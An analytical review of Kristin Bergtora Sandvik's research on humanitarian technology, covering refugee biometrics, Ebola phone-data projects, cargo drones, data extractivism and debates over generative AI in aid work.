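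The biometric system in Kenya's Dadaab camps shows that a technology can create risks by working. It checked refugees' biometric data against data the authorities had collected from Kenyan citizens for elections. This helped establish who was a refugee, but it also connected an aid register to a state that might view refugees as a security problem. The article adds that successful trials in camps helped make the technology acceptable elsewhere, so refugees bore risks for the benefit of citizens in safer countries. The word "experiment" fits this case least well. After fifteen years and 125 sites, biometrics was no longer new, and the article itself calls it "established", though still experimental in some respects.

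During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, aid organisations, academics and journalists pressed mobile phone companies for call detail records, the logs a network keeps of its customers' calls. These records are highly sensitive because the people in them are easy to identify. The organisations hoped to use them to coordinate the response and trace the contacts of infected people, and in some places they got the data.

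Call records could not be used to trace contacts. Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's body fluids, but a call record gives only a phone's approximate location, so two people may appear in the same area without ever having met. At the time there was no tested method of digital contact tracing for any disease. The paper concludes that the organisations probably broke the law, but it treats the waste as the more serious harm. Data projects took money and attention from a response that already lacked a clear centre of command, and organisations with different data sets reached conflicting conclusions. Planners might still learn something about travel between districts from approximate locations, but that use would also have needed testing first.

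The cargo drones were at an earlier stage. Matternet, a start-up, flew blood samples from clinics to hospitals in Maseru, the capital of Lesotho, for HIV testing. In Lilongwe, Malawi, it spent one week adapting its drones to the local geography and held the first official test launch over the densely populated city the next week. In 2014, Médecins Sans Frontières tried Matternet's drones in Papua New Guinea as part of its work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The drones were faster than ground transport and local people were supportive, but two of the six prototypes were lost. The range was only 28 kilometres, and staff had to swap the batteries by hand. If a drone goes down with a blood sample, the patient may not get a diagnosis, and a stranger may find the patient's personal data.

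The companies were also in Africa because aviation rules kept drones out of most civil airspace in Europe and North America, while African skies had less air traffic. The founder of Zipline, which delivers blood by drone in Rwanda, said that success there would speed up adoption in the United States. Sandvik had made the point more sharply in the title of a 2016 PRIO blog post, "How Africa was Deployed to Rescue Drones".

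### Three kinds of harm

The article identifies three kinds of possible harm. The first concerns how harm is distributed. A system that determines who receives aid also determines who bears the risk of error, and agencies may accept lower standards for people in emergencies than elsewhere. The second is resource scarcity, as in the Ebola response, where an ineffective tool used up money and staff time. The third is legal liability and reputational damage for the aid organisation itself. People who no longer trust an agency may stop letting it in.

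The authors then test a project against the principles that aid organisations already profess:

- *Do no harm* puts the burden of proof on the organisation that introduces the technology.
- *Humanity* requires it to compare the technology with other ways to relieve suffering, and to give the people affected a way to hold it to account.
- *Neutrality and impartiality* call for openness about how it chose the technology and whom it will serve. Biometric registration that favours one group would probably violate both.
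- *Independence* means asking who else stands to gain, whether a company, a government or an army.

This is a useful set of questions, but it gives no way to weigh the answers. For example, a drone might save many patients and also help its manufacturer enter the American market. Later writers have proposed adding robot ethics to the humanitarian principles, so that an assessment also covers the design of the machine. *Do no harm* also warns that agencies could treat harm as a technical matter and never ask why they considered refugees suitable test subjects.

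### The cost of doing nothing

Supporters of cargo drones can reply that people also die because of caution. About 10,000 children in Malawi died of HIV-related diseases in 2014, and fewer than half of them were receiving treatment. If drones could get test results to clinics sooner, each year of careful preparation would delay treatment for some children.

*Do no harm* argues that the choice is seldom between a drone and nothing. The same money might pay for motorcycles, nurses or a better road, and a slogan such as "Africa needs drones more than roads" discourages the comparison. Pointing to these alternatives is a good answer to a sales pitch, but it is less satisfactory where there really is no alternative. The paper accepts that an emergency can justify faster testing if someone sets the limits beforehand. It also admits that it is difficult to prove that an untested method will do no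 harm. Taken literally, its burden of proof would stop the first trial of almost anything. It seems sensible to read it as allowing a small trial with consent and a rule for stopping.

Better evidence has since come from Rwanda, where Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Global Health*, examined 12,733 orders of blood products that drones delivered between 2017 and 2019. Delivery was on average 79 minutes faster than the estimated drive, saving between 3 and 211 minutes depending on the distance and the road. After a year, the number of blood units that expired unused had fallen by 67 per cent.

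This shows that cargo drones work for delivering blood in Rwanda. It doesn't show whether fewer patients died or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, so the question about scarce resources remains open. The question about motives is open too. Zipline now also delivers in the United States, much as its founder predicted, and it is fair to ask what the Rwandans who lived under the early flights got in return. They got at least a faster blood service, a greater benefit than Ebola patients got from the phone records.

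### A tracing app in Norway

Sandvik has also written about Smittestopp, the contact-tracing app that Norway's public health institute launched in April 2020. The app recorded users' movements by GPS and Bluetooth and stored the data centrally. In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority moved to ban this, and the institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. A new version released in December kept no central record of users' movements. In September 2022, Sandvik took part in a PRIO event on what Norway had learned about the app and contact tracing from two years of the pandemic.

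Much of the 2017 argument fits the Norwegian app. The authorities released an untested tool in an emergency, when doing something seemed better than waiting, and they collected far more data than the task turned out to require. But Norwegians could decline to install the app and had a regulator that could stop it within two months, whereas a refugee in Dadaab whose fingerprints went into a shared database had no way to refuse and no such regulator. The concept of experimentation therefore applies in a rich democracy, but the worst of the harm that Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald describe comes from people's inability to refuse or complain.

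## Data extraction and generative AI in aid

In *Humanitarian Extractivism* (2023), Sandvik argues that collecting data from people in crisis shifts power towards states, companies and aid organisations. The book focuses on people such as a refugee in Dadaab who cannot keep her fingerprints out of a shared database. Sandvik calls this process humanitarian extractivism. The word "extractivism" usually refers to mining and similar industries, which take raw materials from a place and leave little of the profit there.

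### The digital body

Sandvik starts from the digital body, a person's data in aid systems. In *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies*, a review of three books on digital aid, Fast (2026) explains that it has four elements. The legal element is a person's status, such as registered refugee or asylum seeker. Legibility lets an agency distinguish a foreigner from a displaced citizen with papers or a citizen whom the state does not recognise. The relational element is DNA and other data that show who is related to whom, and the vulnerable element is membership of a group such as children. Together they make what Sandvik calls a "body double", which an agency often deals with before it deals with the person.

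People need a digital identity to receive aid and protection, so anyone who refuses to give data risks going without. UNHCR, for example, stores the data in PRIMES, a large system that holds biometric records and case files and can exchange data with the registers of governments, other UN agencies and companies. Sandvik calls such systems "superplatforms". Each connection may spare a refugee a second registration, but it also adds another way to access the data.

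Sandvik calls the result the "centralisation of vulnerability". A thief who broke into a camp office could take only that camp's paper files, but a shared platform exposes many more people at once. It can also keep their data long after the emergency, so a child who fled at six may still be at risk at forty. Centralisation also concentrates power, because whoever controls the platform can decide which categories people must fit and who else may see their records.

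### The Red Cross breach and a baby's necklace

Two of the book's cases show different parts of this process. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that hackers had accessed data from its Restoring Family Links programme, which helps people find relatives they have lost contact with through war, disaster or migration. The ICRC said the breach affected more than 515,000 people, including missing people and detainees. Families have to say who their missing relative is and where they might be, and the same information would be useful to someone hunting that person.

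The breach is strong evidence that centralising data makes it vulnerable, since one attack reached the data of half a million people. It does less to show that aid agencies extract data, because the families gave theirs to get something they badly wanted. Even a careful agency with a good reason to hold data can endanger people by holding so much of it.

The other case is Khushi Baby, a necklace for infants with a digital chip inside, which came out of Wearables for Good, an innovation challenge UNICEF ran in 2015. The idea came from a university course on appropriate technology. By Sandvik's account, it grew into a "sophisticated biometric surveillance platform" that collected data on babies, mothers, families and health workers. She sees in it a "dematerialisation of aid", in which the aim shifts from providing a service to gathering data.

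Here the word "extractivism" fits better, because the data collection expanded beyond the necklace. But health workers need records to know which children they have treated, and a growing database doesn't prove that the babies got less care, so it can't show on its own that data had replaced the service.

### Extractivism and technocolonialism

Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2025), also reviewed by Fast, discusses many of the same issues. Madianou argues that digital technology in aid reworks colonial relationships, especially inequalities of race and gender. One of her main examples is the registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. UNHCR recorded them as "Myanmar nationals", a label that many saw as erasing their identity. They protested because of the label and because they feared that their data would reach the government of Myanmar, which they had fled. The data did reach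 that government several years later.

Sandvik would recognise every step of this, and the 2017 article she wrote with Jacobsen and McDonald had already traced biometrics to colonial fingerprinting. Madianou draws on postcolonial theory and the Black radical tradition to ask why the burden falls on the people it does, while Sandvik works from humanitarian studies and asks what agencies collect, who gains power from it and what new risks follow. Sandvik's concept can therefore describe a data grab in a country with no colonial past, but it explains less about why refugees in Bangladesh had so little power to begin with.

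Madianou and Sandvik also differ on remedies. Madianou calls for technology designed from the bottom up and for a humanitarianism centred on social justice. Sandvik presents herself as an insider and "critical friend" of the sector. Fast reads this stance as a substitute for concrete proposals.

### Can anyone target aid without data?

Reviewers found the diagnosis persuasive. Düchting, of the Centre for Humanitarian Action, called the book an "invitation to dialogue" and praised Sandvik for keeping people at the centre of a subject that changes quickly. Fast found all three books convincing but thought their selection of cases showed technology at its worst. She also wanted practical steps, especially since the United States in 2025 closed USAID, the aid agency that had paid for much of the sector's data infrastructure.

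Fast's best counterexample comes from the West African Ebola outbreak. Many frontline health workers had no phone credit or stable internet connection, so they sent in no figures. Officials took the missing figures to mean there were no cases, which slowed efforts to contain the disease. In the same outbreak, organisations used a texting platform to pick up rumours about Ebola and answer them quickly by text message and radio.

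This is a serious objection to any general suspicion of data, because an agency that does not know where people are sick or hungry will send help to the wrong place. But counting Ebola cases by district does not require iris scans, and a food agency can check for double claims without giving a government access to the register. The objection justifies collecting data for a specific purpose, but it does much less to justify keeping the data indefinitely and connecting it to other systems, as Sandvik describes.

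Agencies may be unable to keep the two apart, which is the harder problem. Writing as a policy adviser at the ICRC, Devidal says in *Lost in digital translation?* (2024) that most agencies lack the means to manage digital risk. Host governments may also demand data as a condition for letting an agency work. Fast mentions that some aid recipients in Ukraine have asked agencies to delete their data, a remedy that leaves the choice to the people registered.

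### Three commentaries in 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Sandvik published three commentaries on AI in aid the following summer. In *AI in Aid* (2023), published in July, she and Jumbert found that no major donor country engaged extensively with AI in its humanitarian policy. Many had national AI strategies, but these barely touched on foreign policy. The American strategy, for example, did not consider emergencies or armed conflict. Sandvik and Jumbert called their observations tentative and discussed only a handful of countries by name.

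Norway was then replacing a humanitarian strategy that expired at the end of 2023, and Sandvik and Jumbert used it as their example. They asked what Norway's interests in AI were, whether it should treat AI as a public good, what "meaningful" accountability would require, and whether a country proud of its high levels of trust should rethink trust where AI was involved. They then made three proposals for donors in general:

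- Pay for and politically support standards on AI in aid, including its use in everyday administration, and legal accountability for it.
- Build knowledge of AI among host governments, fieldworkers and communities in crisis as well as donors and international agencies.
- Revive rights-based approaches, with a focus on enforceable collective rights.

The last proposal is the most ambitious and the least developed. Lohne and Sandvik pointed out in 2017 that refugees often have rights but nobody to claim them from, and making those rights collective does not create a court where refugees could claim them. Sandvik had also written with Kaja Borchgrevink about the "afterlife" of rights-based approaches as a buzzword, so she knew how easily the phrase could lose its force.

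Later in July, Sandvik (2023) discussed aid workers in *Taking stock*. She had asked two chatbots about herself. The answer from Google's Bard listed prizes she had never won, while ChatGPT's gave her a doctorate in anthropology and no law degree. Such errors are merely annoying for a professor, but a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières could lose the trust of patients who read that she has no medical degree.

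Much of the piece is about ordinary office work. AI could write grant applications for small organisations that can't afford a professional, which ought to help them compete. But Sandvik suspected that donors who received many polished and very similar proposals might rely even more on personal ties and established names. She also warned staff about typing sensitive questions about host communities into systems that use prompts for training. Refugees would use these tools too, and she worried about what it would mean for them to have the free versions while others paid for better ones.

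### Governable but mischaracterised

In August came Sandvik and Lidén (2023), in *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?*, the most theoretical of the three commentaries. They argue that accountability for generative AI in aid involves three debates that people usually conduct separately:

- *AI in global politics.* The usual demand is that organisations document how their systems work and allow audits. Generative AI makes this harder because it automates the selection of data and the presentation of results as well as the analysis.
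- *Aid itself.* Agencies answer mainly to donors. Sandvik and Lidén trace this to inequalities in world politics and think it has no technological fix.
- *Digital tools in aid.* These tools create new dangers, but agencies also promote them as a way to become more accountable, for example through better feedback from recipients.

Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to summarise complaints from a camp, and the summary omits one about a violent guard. Someone from the AI debate would ask whether anyone can trace the omission. A critic of aid would ask whether the agency had to act on the complaint. A third question is whether the chatbot made complaining easier or just gave managers a tidier report, and answering any one of these questions is little use without answering the others.

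Sandvik, a lawyer, and Lidén, a philosopher, doubted that law would do better than voluntary ethics. Many humanitarians had lost faith in voluntary ethics and hoped it would. Existing law was insufficient, and new law was slow to make and open to lobbying. They saw EU data protection rules as a useful but partial start and thought the AI Act, then still a draft, might set a precedent. Aid organisations also tend to dislike regulation, and general rules are hard to write for a technology with such varied uses, especially in countries at war.

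Sandvik and Lidén argued that international humanitarian law would not fill the gap, because it deals mainly with combat and covers little of everyday aid work. *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026) has since addressed the narrower question of whether states may appropriately rely on AI for the humanitarian activities that this law does regulate. The paper could clarify governments' duties, but it does little to fill the gap that Sandvik and Lidén identified for NGOs' routine decisions.

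They conclude that generative AI is "not ungovernable, but it is mischaracterized". They see its use in aid as humanitarian experimentation on an unprecedented scale, across the whole sector. Agencies therefore have to answer both for each tool and for how the tools together change the way agencies govern people in crisis.

### Four frames and three tasks

By 2024 Sandvik thought the sector's many discussions of AI ethics had become too similar and too open-ended. In *Framing Humanitarian AI Conversations*, Sandvik (2024) asks what humanitarians mean when they say an AI problem needs ethics, and whether there should be a separate humanitarian AI ethics. She groups the discussions under four frames: perspectives on technology, AI imaginaries, experimentation and ethics.

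Her earlier writing helps to show what is at issue in each frame, and two colleagues who disagree about a chatbot may disagree about only one of them. People who see AI as a toolbox have a different perspective on technology from people who see it as a question of power. An imaginary, in social science, is a shared picture of the future, such as the belief that AI will rescue an overstretched aid system. The experimentation frame concerns who bears the risk when nobody knows whether a tool works. The ethics frame concerns how ethics can guide a decision but can also serve as a substitute for binding rules.

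In *Calibrating AI/d talk*, a commentary, Sandvik (2025) treats AI as a buzzword in "aid talk", the discussions in which aid workers and commentators consider what aid is for and how to improve it. She dates "peak hype" to 2024. The subtitle names three tasks, "framing perceptions, reframing policy, and deframing knowledge". The first two continue the work of 2023 and 2024 on how people see AI and what donors should do about it. "Deframing" presumably means questioning the assumptions behind what people in the sector think they know.

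### What aid workers do with AI

Use of AI in the aid sector grew quickly. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian AI revisited*, Sarah Spencer recalls that in 2021 she struggled to find enough interviewees who understood both AI and aid. In 2025 a global survey drew 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories. Vinck and Pham (2026) report in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* that 93 per cent of respondents had used AI, but only 22 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. A follow-up in January 2026 put use at 95 per cent.

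The survey grew out of a LinkedIn poll, as its organisers describe in Hall, Johnson and Parkinson (2025), *How can artificial intelligence research be designed with community engagement at heart?* People who answer such a poll are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so 93 per cent is likely too high for the whole sector. The figure for policies is more informative, since even this interested group seldom reported having a policy.

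These results support Sandvik and Lidén on accountability, but only partly on experimentation. A fundraiser who uses ChatGPT to polish a grant proposal is not experimenting on refugees. Some agencies have also been cautious about the most dangerous uses. The Norwegian Refugee Council's AI lead told Future of Good, in *Custom LLMs and collaborative datasets*, that AI tools for direct use by aid recipients were on hold because the organisation lacked the capacity to do them properly.

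The claim is stronger for what people in the sector call "shadow AI". CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline*, an account of a panel in Geneva, reports that staff use public AI tools without approval to translate, assess needs and manage information. A bad translation of a refugee's account can harm her, and the aid agency may not know that a machine produced it. Nobody is recording the results of this use because it was not planned as a trial.

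Much recent work proposes dealing with such problems through standards and purchasing. Spencer's paper discusses standards, procurement and assurance (checking that a system does what its supplier claims). Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, concentrates on how agencies buy AI. This approach is more practical than most of what Sandvik has proposed, though she and Jacobsen had listed contracts among the mechanisms that might bind an aid organisation. A contract can require tests and audits, or forbid a company to reuse refugees' data. To keep caseworkers from using free chatbots on their own phones, however, an agency needs an approved tool good enough that staff prefer it.

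The case for using more AI has grown stronger as funding has fallen. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* describes 20 projects, at a time when crises affect nearly 240 million people. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan (2026) wants aid groups to be among AI's strongest advocates, with evidence and strict safeguards. IFHV's *AI in the Era of Humanitarian Reset* raises the question of whether communities in crisis can bear the consequences if agencies don't explore these tools.

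Sandvik and Jumbert had accepted part of this argument in 2023, when they wrote that unmet needs were a reason to use AI. The disagreement is mostly about what budget cuts do to safeguards. Vinck and Pham, who founded the data collection tool KoboToolbox, call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" and ask who can say no to it. An agency that adopts AI because it has lost half its staff may have nobody left to check the output. But a refugee may well prefer a machine translation to no translation. Annan's conditions seem right, but meeting them would require funding.

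### Where Sandvik stands on AI risk

Sandvik treats AI risk mainly as harm that aid workers and people in crisis face now or will face soon. Her 2023 commentaries discuss false statements about individuals, exposed personal data, biased recommendations and surveillance. The largest danger they describe is misinformation, which she thought could move stock markets, disrupt trade and perhaps trigger a conflict. Her main concern throughout is who will be held accountable for the harm.

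The only reference to loss of control in those three commentaries is the word "singularity", which usually means the idea that AI will at some point move beyond human control or understanding. Sandvik and Lidén include it in a list of concerns in global AI debates, without discussing it or taking a view. They also mention a suggestion that generative AI may be "the next AK-47", without endorsing it. Readers from AI safety could misread their word "ungovernable", which refers to whether laws and institutions can hold anyone responsible, not to an AI system resisting its operators.

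Sandvik comes closest to a general forecast in *Taking stock*, where she remarks that the change would differ from what is usually promised in "either salvational or dystopian tech talk". She expected it to be "both mundane and incremental" and yet to fundamentally disrupt humanitarianism. This is a prediction about aid work, and it would be a stretch to read it as a judgement on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. In a 2025 commentary, she called the impact on the sector "transformative but unpredictable". This is the latest text on AI in PRIO's list of her publications, so her published views there predate the AI systems of 2026.

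Others in the sector have begun to cite wider warnings about AI. An article in Humanitarian Alternatives (2026) opens with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could profoundly undermine human societies. It then discusses "participation washing", a danger much closer to Sandvik's concerns, in which an agency uses AI to reach far more people and calls this participation, whether or not those people have any influence.
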